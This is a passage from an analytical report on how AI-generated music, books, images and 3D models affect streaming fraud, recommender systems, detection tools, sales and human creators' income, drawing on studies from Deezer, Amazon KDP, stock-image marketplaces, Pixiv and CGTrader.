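Payment rules can make this fraud harder. According to McEvoy, Deezer pays much less for a user's plays beyond the first 1,000. In the example above, the fraudster would need at least 2,000 accounts to earn the full rate on 2 million plays. CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023) describes a different rule, which Spotify announced in 2023. A track earns nothing unless it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, so the fraudster could spread 2 million plays over at most 2,000 songs and still be paid for all of them. The rule also takes money from real musicians with tiny audiences, although tracks below the threshold account for only 0.5% of Spotify's streams.

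Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it detects from the royalty calculation, but it still pays for genuine plays of generated songs. (Music In Africa reports that all detected tracks are excluded from royalties, which contradicts Deezer's own account.) The genuine plays also dilute the royalty pool. At 0.15% to 0.45% of streams, they would cost an artist who earns €10,000 about €15 to €45, if they came on top of all other listening. Excluding generated songs from recommendations probably helps keep this loss small.

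Generated music is also only part of the fraud problem. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent in 2025. If generated tracks had 1% to 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, they accounted for between a tenth and a third of all fraudulent streams. Most fraudulent streams were therefore of music that Deezer's detector did not class as fully generated, so a service that identifies every generated song would still need to catch bots.

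Estimates for the whole industry are much rougher. Morgan Hayduk, who runs a company that detects streaming fraud, told McEvoy that each percentage point of market share is worth a couple of hundred million dollars and that the loss is at least a billion. At that rate, fake plays of generated songs would be worth about $170 million to $510 million a year if they made up the same share of streams on every service as on Deezer and no service caught any. The billion-dollar figure must therefore include other kinds of fraud or assume a larger share of streams.

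Fake plays also corrupt the data that recommender systems learn from. IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members*, which advises independent European record companies, notes that early streams can affect whether a song enters charts and playlists and how visible it is in recommendations. A scorer like the one Google uses for new content counts good clicks, so a song with 2 good clicks in 10 showings looks mediocre. If bots add 90 plays that all last long enough to count as good clicks, the song has 92 in 100, and the software will treat it as a near-certain success.

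Bots can mislead collaborative filtering too. If they play famous songs to pass as normal users, the software may infer that fans of those songs also like the fraudster's tracks. Withholding royalties doesn't correct either error, so the platform must also remove the fake plays from the data its models learn from. Otherwise they could do the same damage as the false download counts in Music Lab, even if the fraudster only wants royalties.

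### What listeners say they want

In November 2025 and again in 2026, Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asked the questions about recommendations and filters only to people who use music streaming services.

| Opinion about fully generated music | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It should have a clear label | 80% | 80% |
| I want to know if my service recommends it | 73% | 72% |
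| It should stay out of the main charts | 52% | 60% |
| I would like to filter it out | 45% | 41% |

Most people want to know whether the music they hear is AI-generated, but only a minority want to remove it. Lanternier has cited "clear user demand" for the search filter, which is fair if it means that many people would use one. That doesn't show that most listeners support excluding all generated music from recommendations. In 2026, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully generated song at least once out of curiosity, down five points from the year before.

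People also distinguish between uses of AI. According to Wendel, 54% find it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% accept the use of AI to produce, mix or master one. In Brazil, 61% think AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% overall. The share of Americans who think so fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. Michigan Public describes a separate survey by the data company Luminate, which found that net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, though about a third of people were indifferent.

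The best-known result comes from a blind test in the 2025 survey. People heard two generated songs and one real one, and 97% couldn't tell the difference. If they had to classify each song separately, about 87% would have failed by guessing, since a guesser gets all three right one time in eight. The higher failure rate suggests that these particular songs misled people, perhaps because the generated ones sounded more human than people expected. The test shows that generated music can pass as human, but three songs are too few to estimate how often it does.

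Even so, the test suggests that recommender systems can miss people's objections to generated music. People who can't hear that a song is generated won't skip it for that reason, so a system that learns from plays and skips can't detect their objection. Their engagement can therefore differ widely from their stated preference. Labeling generated songs lets people act on that preference.

Deezer makes a similar point by noting that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully generated music, while 57% of new customers had some in theirs. These figures come from different groups, so they can't show how many listeners are mistaken. But they add up to well over 100%, so if the groups are even roughly similar, many people have saved generated songs without realising it.

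### What the detector can and cannot identify

Deezer has a commercial interest in these findings. It has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to check its charts. Deezer's sales page, *Detect AI music*, presents the 97% result as a reason to buy the detector. The product is more attractive if the flood of generated music is large, fraud is widespread and listeners can't hear the difference. However, Deezer's researchers have also published detailed accounts of the limits of such detectors.

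Many music generators produce a compressed code and then use a decoder to expand it into sound. The decoder inserts new audio samples at fixed intervals, which leaves small peaks at particular frequencies. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Deezer researchers, proves mathematically why the peaks appear. People can rarely hear them, but software can detect them. Their position depends on the decoder's design, so they can also reveal which generator made a track.

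Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 uploads of each kind a day, about 180 generated tracks would get through and fewer than nine human ones would be kept out of recommendations. Deezer labels whole albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors further.

These rates may not hold for unfamiliar generators, because Deezer can measure its misses only on tracks whose origin it knows. An early detector that Deezer's researchers built also reached 99.8% accuracy, but changing a song's pitch or saving it in a different format made detection much less accurate. Their paper, *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024), also warned about unfamiliar generators and the difficulty of explaining a verdict to someone who wants to contest it. Any generated song that evades the detector counts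 as human in Deezer's statistics, so generated music's true share of uploads and streams could be higher.

AI-assisted music is harder still. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, another Deezer study, took 150 recordings with separate vocals and accompaniment. They passed one part at a time through a neural audio codec, which leaves the same kind of traces as a generator, then mixed the two parts again. A standard detector, which had classified the wholly real and wholly processed versions perfectly, had only two possible answers for these mixed tracks:

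| Volume of the processed part | Vocals processed | Accompaniment processed |
|---|---|---|
| Much quieter (−12 dB) | 12% | 97% |
| Unchanged | 55% | 99% |
| Much louder (+12 dB) | 89% | 100% |

*Share of mixed tracks that the detector classed as fully generated.*

The difference probably arises because the detector examines high frequencies, where drums and other percussion usually dominate. Separating the vocals from the accompaniment first didn't solve the problem, because traces of the accompaniment remained in the vocals. When the accompaniment had been processed, the detector classed the separated real vocals as generated 95% of the time. The researchers' own method, which also estimates how loud each part is, did better but still made many mistakes.

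Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, propose to estimate a proportion instead of giving a yes or no. If $E_i$ is the sound energy of part $i$, such as the drums or the bass, they define the AI share as

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} E_i}{\sum_{i} E_i}.$$

If generated drums carry 40% of a track's energy and people played everything else, $\alpha$ is 0.4. The study used 21,212 mixes made from 240 tracks, again with a codec to imitate generated parts. A yes-or-no detector typically gave mixes a score near 0.05 when $\alpha$ was below 0.5, and near 0.97 when it was above 0.9. It detected generated drums and guitar well but often missed generated vocals and bass. A model trained to estimate $\alpha$ directly was off by 0.076 on average.

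However, loudness is a poor measure of who did the work. A songwriter might write and sing a song over a generated backing track that makes up most of the sound. If Deezer's product behaves like the detector in Rigaud's test, it would treat this song as fully generated and never recommend it. A song with a generated voice over a real band might not be flagged. The planned search filter will not cover AI-assisted tracks, which Lanternier says remain harder to detect, but the detector could still misclassify them.

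### Spotify's rules on spam and invented artists

Spotify first targeted uploaders' behaviour instead of the sound of their music. In September 2025 it said that it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months. Spotify didn't say how many of these were generated, and spam includes duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks, so the figure is not a count of generated songs, though it is sometimes taken as one. Spotify announced a filter to identify spam tracks and their uploaders and stop recommending them. It also promised not to rank songs lower because their makers disclosed using AI.

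Under a rule Spotify added in August 2026, an "AI Persona" badge marks profiles whose name and pictures present a realistic but invented person. The badge was due to appear from mid-September. Spotify leaves these artists out of its recommendations by default, though a listener who follows one may still get its songs. Carman (2026) notes in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI* that most of their music is probably generated too, but the badge concerns the artist and not the song. Spotify relies on artists to declare their personas and also checks profiles itself, starting with those above a certain audience size, and artists can appeal.

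Other services combine different measures, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*. Tidal's policy is to label fully generated tracks and stop paying royalties on them. Qobuz planned to label them and remove those that impersonate artists or are used to manipulate streams. Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to declare which tracks are generated.

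Spotify and Deezer use different tests, so a song could be recommended on one service but not the other. A real band that presents itself as a realistic invented singer could lose its recommendations on Spotify but keep them on Deezer. A generated song from a profile with no such singer could be left out of Deezer's recommendations but remain eligible for Spotify's, if the spam filter doesn't catch it.

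## Self-published books on Amazon: generated titles and revenue per book

Amazon, unlike Deezer, lets generated books compete with human-written ones largely unlabelled, so their sales give a better idea of how generated work does when a platform doesn't restrict it. Anyone can publish an ebook through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, at almost no cost and without an editor's approval.

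### From upload to reader

Readers find self-published books through search, advertisements, lists of related books and sales rankings. Amazon's sales rank gives more weight to recent sales, so a burst of purchases after release can move a new book up the bestseller lists, where more people see it. These lists resemble the ordered list in Music Lab and could produce cumulative advantage in the same way.

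Amazon's algorithm may also reward authors who publish often. The romance novelist Coral Hart told The Guardian that it favours people who can produce a new book at least once a month (reported in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions*, 2026). Hart used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year, according to Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing*. The books reportedly sold about 50,000 copies in total, an average of about 250 each.

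Many people read these books through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that costs $12 a month. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that about half of the ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025 were included in it at the start of 2026. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each book, so they risk little by trying an unknown author. Amazon pays authors from a royalty pool like those of the music services, but divides it according to how many pages of their books are read.

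Amazon KDP requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, images or translations to Amazon, but not AI-assisted work. Text that a model wrote counts as generated even if the author then edits it heavily. Amazon doesn't show these disclosures to readers. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived copies of the guidelines with the live page on November 28, 2026, and found the same rule in all of them. Entangled Text sells an AI writing tool, but anyone can check the archived copies.

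Amazon has tightened its limits on uploads. In September 2023 it set a limit of three new titles a day, although it said it had not yet seen a spike in publishing (Publishers Weekly, *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*). The limit became ten titles a week in 2025 and two per format per week on September 21, 2026, according to Holloway's *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (2026). That still allows about a hundred ebooks a year, far more than a human novelist needs. But it would slow down Bill Johns, who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale and, as Krass reports, tries to generate ten more every week. The two main studies of this market use data from before the latest limit.

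### Many more books, most of them little read

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks in all 30 of Amazon's categories. Releases rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They classed a book as containing AI text if Pangram flagged any part of its preview.

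| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Ebooks without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near zero | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

The last column is calculated from the other two. As with Deezer's uploads, the number of works without detected AI stayed fairly level, and books with AI text account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2022. Pangram flagged almost nothing published between 2020 and 2022, when few authors had AI writing tools, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

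Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they measured usage by the number of customer ratings, adjusted to estimate how many each book would have six years after release. Ratings are an imperfect substitute for sales. In a separate sample, the correlation between log ratings and log sales reached 0.6 about seven months after release.

Books with AI text typically got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, largely because new authors and authors whose earlier books did poorly use AI most. Among books by the same author, those with AI text got about 29% fewer ratings in 2025. The extreme cases sell almost nothing. One author in the data had 456 titles with a total of 37 ratings.

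The average new book therefore found fewer readers, but the number of modestly used books rose. For example, if 10% of 1,000 new books find 50 readers each, that makes 100 books. If releases triple to 3,000 and the share falls to 5%, it makes 150. The extra releases did not improve the top 200 books in each category and month, but lower-ranked books were used more than books at the same ranks had been before.

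### How the consumer-surplus estimate works

Consumer surplus is the value people get from what they buy, beyond what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a nested logit model, a standard tool in economics for valuing a set of choices. In this model, the surplus from a year's new books is proportional to

$$\ln\!\left[1+\Big(\sum_j e^{\delta_j/(1-\sigma)}\Big)^{1-\sigma}\right].$$

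Here $\delta_j$ is the average appeal of book $j$, which the economists infer from its usage, and $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely new books substitute for one another. If $\sigma$ is close to 1, a new book mostly takes readers from other new books. If $\sigma$ is 0, new books compete with one another no more than with everything else a person might do, including reading older books.

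The gain from AI is the surplus from all of a year's releases minus the surplus from only those without AI text. With $\sigma = 0.443$, a value from the economists' earlier research, the gain was 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 gain is 9.8% with a $\sigma$ of 0.25 and 3.2% with a $\sigma$ of 0.75.

It is easier to see where these numbers come from if we simplify the formula. Each book's term in the sum is proportional to its usage. If books with AI text have a share $a$ of all usage, and new ebooks are a small part of what people could do with their time, the proportional gain is roughly

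$$(1-a)^{-(1-\sigma)}-1.$$

Setting $a$ to 11.8% reproduces the published 2025 figures almost exactly for all three values of $\sigma$. So more than half of the new books accounted for about an eighth of the usage. In the model, only part of that usage is a gain, because some of those readers would otherwise have chosen another new book.

The model can't show that the flood made readers worse off, because every added title raises the surplus, however bad the book is, and the model doesn't count the time people spend sorting through bad books. Conversable Economist states the condition explicitly, describing more choice among middling books as a modest gain if people can easily ignore the poor ones. The comparison also assumes that books with AI text wouldn't otherwise exist. Some of their authors would presumably have written something without AI, which would make the true gain smaller.

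Earlier estimates were much higher. The January 2026 version, which did not use AI detection, compared a market made up only of books released in 2020–2022 with one made up only of books released in 2023–2025. Surplus rose by 21% with the actual number of books in each period, and by 53% with three times as many books as before. In May, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) gave about 5% and 10% for the same two scenarios.

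Comparing whole periods counts everything else that changed between them as an effect of AI. The scenario with three times as many books also drew at random from all recent books, including human-written ones, so it tripled the number of bestsellers, although few books with AI text become bestsellers. Comparing the same year's releases with and without AI text avoids both problems. The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), says in its abstract that AI books raised surplus "only modestly", but gives no figure there. The drop from as much as a half to a few percent is a good reason to treat any single number here with caution.

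### Sales of books with and without AI text

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction, mostly romance, released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied actual daily sales figures up to June 2026. The researchers obtained the full text of every book and ran each chapter through Pangram, an AI-text detector. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

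| Passages that Pangram flagged | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

*Sales from preorders and the first 90 days after release.*

AI text is rarer here than in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, partly because the sample left out both books with practically no sales and non-fiction categories such as travel, where AI text is most common.

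The books in the bottom row sold less than average, but their share of the sample's quarterly sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The sample excludes all books published before 2023 and nearly all books from traditional publishers. The most successful book in that row sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000, and eight books under one author's name together brought in $1.7 million.

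### Did revenue per book really fall?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the flood caused dilution, in which the average book earns less because the number of books grows faster than demand. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative number of books released in their sample grew 38.3-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. A fairer comparison with quarterly revenue uses the number of books that sold at least one copy in the quarter, which grew 19.2-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by 54%.

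Even this comparison is misleading, because the sample contains no books released before January 2023. In the first quarter every book was new, while three years later most were old, and books usually sell best soon after release. Suppose authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one:

| | Selling books | Revenue | Revenue per selling book |
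|---|---|---|---|
| 1st quarter | 100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 13th quarter | 1,300 | $22,000 | $17 |

Revenue per selling book falls by 83% even though nothing about the market has changed. The growth multiples therefore can't establish dilution, although news coverage of the study has focused on them.

The researchers' second comparison avoids this problem by counting only revenue from preorders and the first 90 days on sale. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, average revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres, and in seven among books with no AI text. Adding poorly selling AI books to the catalogue cannot by itself lower the average for books without AI text, so the decline among those books is the study's best evidence that human authors lost income. Revenue per book rose in 2024, with or without AI text, before it fell.

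The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per book rose by 35% for books with no AI text. AI text arrived latest in this group and remained least common there, as one would expect if AI books cause the losses elsewhere. But this is only one group of genres, and a fashion for fantasy could have had the same effect. The study also has no data from before 2023, so it can't show whether revenue per book was already falling.

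The authors in each group may also have changed. Reimers and Waldfogel report that better authors were using AI by 2025. If successful authors began to use some AI, their books would leave the group with no AI text, and that group's average revenue would fall even if no author earned less.

Detection errors could produce a similar pattern. If Pangram missed a growing number of poorly selling AI books, those books would lower the average for books classed as human. In Pangram's tests, it missed 0.14% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.04% of human text. Those rates are far too low to matter much here, but the researchers can't check them on novels whose authors don't say how they wrote them. The strict definition of "no AI text" is more sensitive to false alarms. If the 0.04% rate applied to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of wholly human novels would have at least one flagged passage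 and move to the middle group, but hardly any would have 25% of their passages flagged.

The choice of a 25% boundary matters less. With a 50% boundary, the top group shrinks to 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales, so its share of sales is still smaller than its share of titles.

### Top positions and Kindle Unlimited

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked at the 25 top-ranked books in their sample for each genre. Books with no AI text held about 88% of these places in the months and genres where AI text was rarest, and about 63% where it was most common. Some of this decline is inevitable, because even if chance alone filled the top 25, the share held by books with no AI text would fall as their share of all books fell. The result confirms that some AI books can rank near the top, but it doesn't show how many sales they took from human authors.

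The Kindle Unlimited result suggests that AI books may do better when readers can try them without paying extra, as the service's subscribers can. The researchers compared the genres with the highest and lowest proportions of Kindle Unlimited titles, leaving out those in between. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text in both groups, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles.

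There are only eight genres, so this comparison depends on a handful of them, and they may differ in many other ways. The sales data don't separate purchases from borrowing, so they can't show that subscribers in particular were reading the AI books. Chakrabarty and colleagues say the result doesn't establish that Kindle Unlimited itself had an effect. The study calculates "revenue" as the number of copies, bought or borrowed, multiplied by the price. This differs from what authors earned, because Amazon takes a commission on sales and pays authors by the page for borrowed books.

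The study also doesn't show whether Amazon's recommender system contributed. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, that a little-known author's book might not even appear among related books because so many AI-generated titles match the same keywords. This is plausible, but the researchers had no data on searches, advertising or what Amazon recommended. They could see only sales ranks, which reflect how well a book sold rather than how often Amazon displayed it.

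### More choice for readers, less income per author

The two studies seem to disagree about human authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that human authors' books earn less, while Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books and their average usage have stayed roughly stable. Reimers and Waldfogel also followed authors in eight small subcategories who published their first book between 2010 and 2022. These authors have published more since 2024, and their output without AI has held steady, according to the latest abstract.

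But the economists' own model implies some loss. Suppose 100 new books without AI text would have had 100 readers each. The 2025 figures correspond to adding 111 books with AI text, which have 11.8% of all readers:

| | Without the AI books | With the AI books |
|---|---|---|
| Total readers | 10,000 | 10,720 |
| Readers per book without AI text | 100 | 95 |
| Readers per book, all books | 100 | 51 |

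Readers gain because more of them find something they want to read. The average audience per book falls by half, but mostly because the new books have so few readers. Each human-written book loses about 5% of its audience, or about 3% or 9% with the economists' other values of $\sigma$. These losses follow from an assumed degree of competition between books, so they aren't independent evidence that human authors lost readers. They do show that readers can gain while authors lose, and that the average for all books can greatly exaggerate the loss for human-written ones.

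A loss of 5% would also be hard to detect in customer ratings, which follow sales only loosely. The studies also average different things. Reimers and Waldfogel used the logarithm of ratings, which mainly reflects how a typical book is doing, while Chakrabarty and colleagues used revenue, which depends heavily on a few bestsellers. If the most successful human authors lost sales while the typical author continued to sell very little, revenue per book would fall much more than Reimers and Waldfogel's measure. Genre fiction may also have suffered more than the 30 categories taken together.

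The higher output of established authors shows that they have not left the market, but it is weak evidence of how much they earn. An author who earns less per book may publish more books to make up the difference.

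## Image and 3D-model marketplaces: whether generated work drives human sellers out

Revenue per book fell on Amazon as generated books multiplied, but AI text spread through every genre, so no unaffected part of the market remained for comparison. One marketplace for stock images (ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license) offers that comparison because it let artists sell generated images in some categories but not others. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this difference in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* to test for crowding out, in which human creators produce less or leave because generated work competes with theirs.

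### A ban that covered only some images

The marketplace, which the paper doesn't name, offers almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay for a subscription that includes a set number of images, all at the same price. The artist gets 33% of the net price, or about $1 for an image licensed under a $30 plan for ten. Buyers find images by typing keywords, and the results aren't personalised. The ranking formula is secret, but it seems to depend mainly on relevance, quality and the artist's past success.

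In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept generated images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It did not allow generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns.

Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 narrow search terms as a small market. The ban applied to 395 of these, such as "Starbucks", but not to terms such as "tennis ball". Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly uploads rise from 40 to 70 for "tennis ball" and from 40 to 50 for "Starbucks". Something unrelated to AI may have raised both, so the method divides the first market's growth (1.75 times) by the second's (1.25 times). That leaves a factor of 1.4, or a 40% rise due to the policy. In logarithms, the estimate is

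$$\beta = \big(\ln Y_{\text{after}} - \ln Y_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{AI allowed}} - \big(\ln Y_{\text{after}} - \ln Y_{\text{before}}\big)_{\text{AI banned}},$$

and the percentage effect is $e^{\beta}-1$. For uploads, $\beta$ was 0.786, which means a rise of 119%. (The paper's introduction quotes the coefficient itself, as 78%.) A newer version of the study, which Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, summarised for a talk in May, has somewhat different numbers:

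| Effect of allowing generated images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All images uploaded | +119% | +136% |
| Human-made images uploaded | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists uploading human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

Both versions find clear crowding out. However, an artist who switches entirely to AI disappears from the fourth row just as one who gives up does, so the figures don't show how many people left. The marketplace also requires a label on images made only partly with AI, so some of the images counted as generated are AI-assisted.

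The brand markets are an imperfect comparison. They followed similar trends before the change, but 82% of their new images sold, compared with 24% elsewhere. If artists switched from generic subjects such as tennis balls to branded ones such as Starbucks cafés, the method would exaggerate the loss of human work. Human output also fell by 14% in the six months before the policy took effect. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to the announcement, but image generators were already available elsewhere, so some buyers may have started making their own generic pictures. The researchers think this unlikely, because buyers use the marketplace largely for its legal guarantees.

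### Lost sales and new sales

Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when. Their main estimate assumes that each sale happened in the month of upload. In an appendix, they instead spread sales over later months, following the pattern in a smaller sample. The published effects imply roughly these sales for every 100 that would have happened without generated images:

| Estimate | Human-made | Generated | Total |
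|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, main | 68 | 80 | 148 |
| 2025, sales spread over later months | 66 | 47 | 113 |
| 2026 | 72 | 110 | 182 |

Human artists lose about 30 sales in every case, while the market gains between 13 and 82. The harm to human sellers is therefore much better established than the size of the benefit to buyers.

Buyers may also have gained from better images. To measure quality, the researchers trained a program on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, it picks the one that sold about 72% of the time. By this measure, the quality of new images rose by about 1% in the 2025 version and 10% in the 2026 version, and the quality of sold images rose too. Human-made uploads also improved slightly, which suggests that the weaker artists left. But the program gives higher scores to images that resemble those that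 sold before, so a generator that imitates popular pictures would score well even if buyers had tired of them.

The evidence on variety is mixed. The 2025 version reports that the images in each market became about 6% more spread out, although the human-made ones became slightly more alike. The 2026 version reports that generated images cluster heavily, which may limit their value, and that human artists move into niches. These findings are compatible because a cluster of similar images can widen the overall spread if it is far from the existing images.

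Human artists' output fell less in markets for pictures of people (17%) than in other markets (23%). Such pictures need a signed release from the person shown, which may be harder to arrange for a generated face. Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are particularly at risk, but their estimates are mixed. Human output fell less in smaller markets (13%) than in larger ones (25%), but a human-made image's chance of selling fell further in the smaller ones.

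In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied artists who did not adopt AI as a main tool on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent image generator launched, the illustrators among them uploaded significantly less, and their posts attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next.

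### CGTrader: many generated models, few sales

CGTrader sells 3D models, which game designers, architects and film-makers use to build scenes. It began accepting AI-generated models around mid-2025, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*. A year later, CGTrader reported that hardly anyone was buying them. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, concluded that AI-generated goods have "almost zero value".

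According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026. The last two figures imply that generated models sold, on average, for about 42% of the price of other models.

The gap between uploads and purchases is weaker evidence that generated models sell poorly than it seems. As with Deezer's figures, the uploads are new, while the purchases come from the whole catalogue of over two million models. CGTrader says listings grew by 18.5%. If this means the catalogue grew by that much, generated models made up about 2.7% of it at the end of the year, close to their 2.6% share of purchases. They would then have sold about as often as the average model, though at lower prices. CGTrader doesn't publish separate sales figures for new human-made models, so their sales can't be compared directly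 with those of new generated models.

Buyers do seem dissatisfied, though. In CGTrader's survey, 20% had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing, and 5% said it worked well. CGTrader has a commercial reason to stress quality, since it promotes a subscription as a way to reach its best-made models. But there are good technical reasons for the complaints. A picture only has to look right, which a buyer can check at a glance. A 3D model has to work inside other software, and one for printing must also be watertight and correctly scaled, or the print fails. This resembles the difference between illustrations and comics on Pixiv, where work that had to fit with other work was harder to replace.

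Prices may also explain part of the contrast. On the image marketplace, a human artist can't charge more for better work, and so loses the sale when a buyer finds a generated image good enough. CGTrader's prices vary, and models with the top three quality ratings earn about two-thirds of the revenue from its main catalogue, which excludes models for 3D printing. A seller of excellent models can therefore earn a living even if cheap ones multiply.

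This contrast may not last, because generated models' share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% during the year, and they made up 24.1% of uploads in the latest month. CGTrader's report gives no figures for how many human sellers left or produced less, so weak sales of generated models don't prove that human sellers are unaffected. Average prices fell by 9.7% as supply outgrew demand, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause, since more than four-fifths of uploads were not generated.

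### Creators competing for exposure

Mathematical models can show when crowding out should stop and when it should continue until no human creators remain. They start from a game in which creators choose what to make and a recommender system divides up the viewers. In Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, $c$ and $s_i$ are the usual lists of numbers for a viewer's taste and creator $i$'s work. The viewer sees that work with probability

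$$p_i(c) = \frac{e^{\,c\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,c\cdot s_j/\tau}}.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so a creator can gain exposure only if others lose it. A higher $\tau$ makes exposure more random. If two works score 0.8 and 0.6 for how well they match a viewer's taste, the better match gets 88% of the exposure when $\tau$ is 0.1 but only 55% when $\tau$ is 1.

Hron and colleagues found that a lot of randomness in recommendations encourages creators to aim for broad appeal, while less randomness leads them to specialise. When a good match raises exposure only slightly, creators do better by appealing a little to everyone. Trial exposure adds randomness, so heavy exploration could make new work blander as a side effect. But the model assumes that creators have no production costs and cannot leave.

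*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) added production costs. Each viewer sees the work that best matches their taste, and a creator's profit is the number of viewers won minus the cost of the work. Suppose two viewers have entirely different tastes, and a work with strengths $a$ and $b$ for them costs $(a^2+b^2)^{k/2}$. A work with a strength of 1 for only one viewer costs 1, while a work with a strength of 1 for both costs $2^{k/2}$. If $k$ is above 2, pleasing both costs more than twice as much as pleasing one, so creators specialise. Specialising lets creators make a profit because fewer of them compete for the same viewers, whereas competition reduces profits to zero if they don't specialise. This result assumes that the platform knows every viewer's taste and every work perfectly.

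### Adding a generator that costs almost nothing

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, added a generator to such a game. They divided exposure in proportion to output, adjusted for quality. A simplified example shows how this can push a human creator's revenue below cost. Ten illustrators each upload ten pictures a month, at a cost of €600 per illustrator. The platform pays €0.01 for each of its million monthly views, or €10,000 a month in total. All pictures are equally good.

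| Generated pictures | Each illustrator's share of views | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | €1,000 | €400 |
| 50 | 6.7% | €667 | €67 |
| 100 | 5% | €500 | −€100 |
| 200 | 3.3% | €333 | −€267 |

With 100 generated pictures, illustrators lose money until four have left, and the remaining six then earn €625 each. With 200, even the last illustrator would earn only €476, so all ten leave.

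In Yao's model, however, the generator learns from human work and produces less when people do. If it makes two pictures for every human one, it starts with 200 but makes only 100 after five illustrators have left, and the remaining five earn €667 each. Those five therefore survive only if the generator produces less when people stop uploading; otherwise none do. A generator that a company has already trained would keep producing as much, at least until its style went out of date.

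Yao and colleagues prove that, with a large audience and many creators, the generator reduces total human output by at most a limited factor. Their cost formula also makes it easier for human creators to stay, because producing a tiny amount costs almost nothing. They can always cut back instead of quitting, whereas the illustrators above have to cover €600 or leave.

In another version of the game, creators can use the generator themselves for free. This version has an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to it. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them switch, and only the most efficient continue without AI. In simulations, a better generator reduced total human output but raised the average output and earnings of those still working without AI. The stock-image data only partly fit this. Dividing sales of human-made images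 by the number of artists making them shows a fall of about 12% per artist in the 2025 version and almost no change in the 2026 version.

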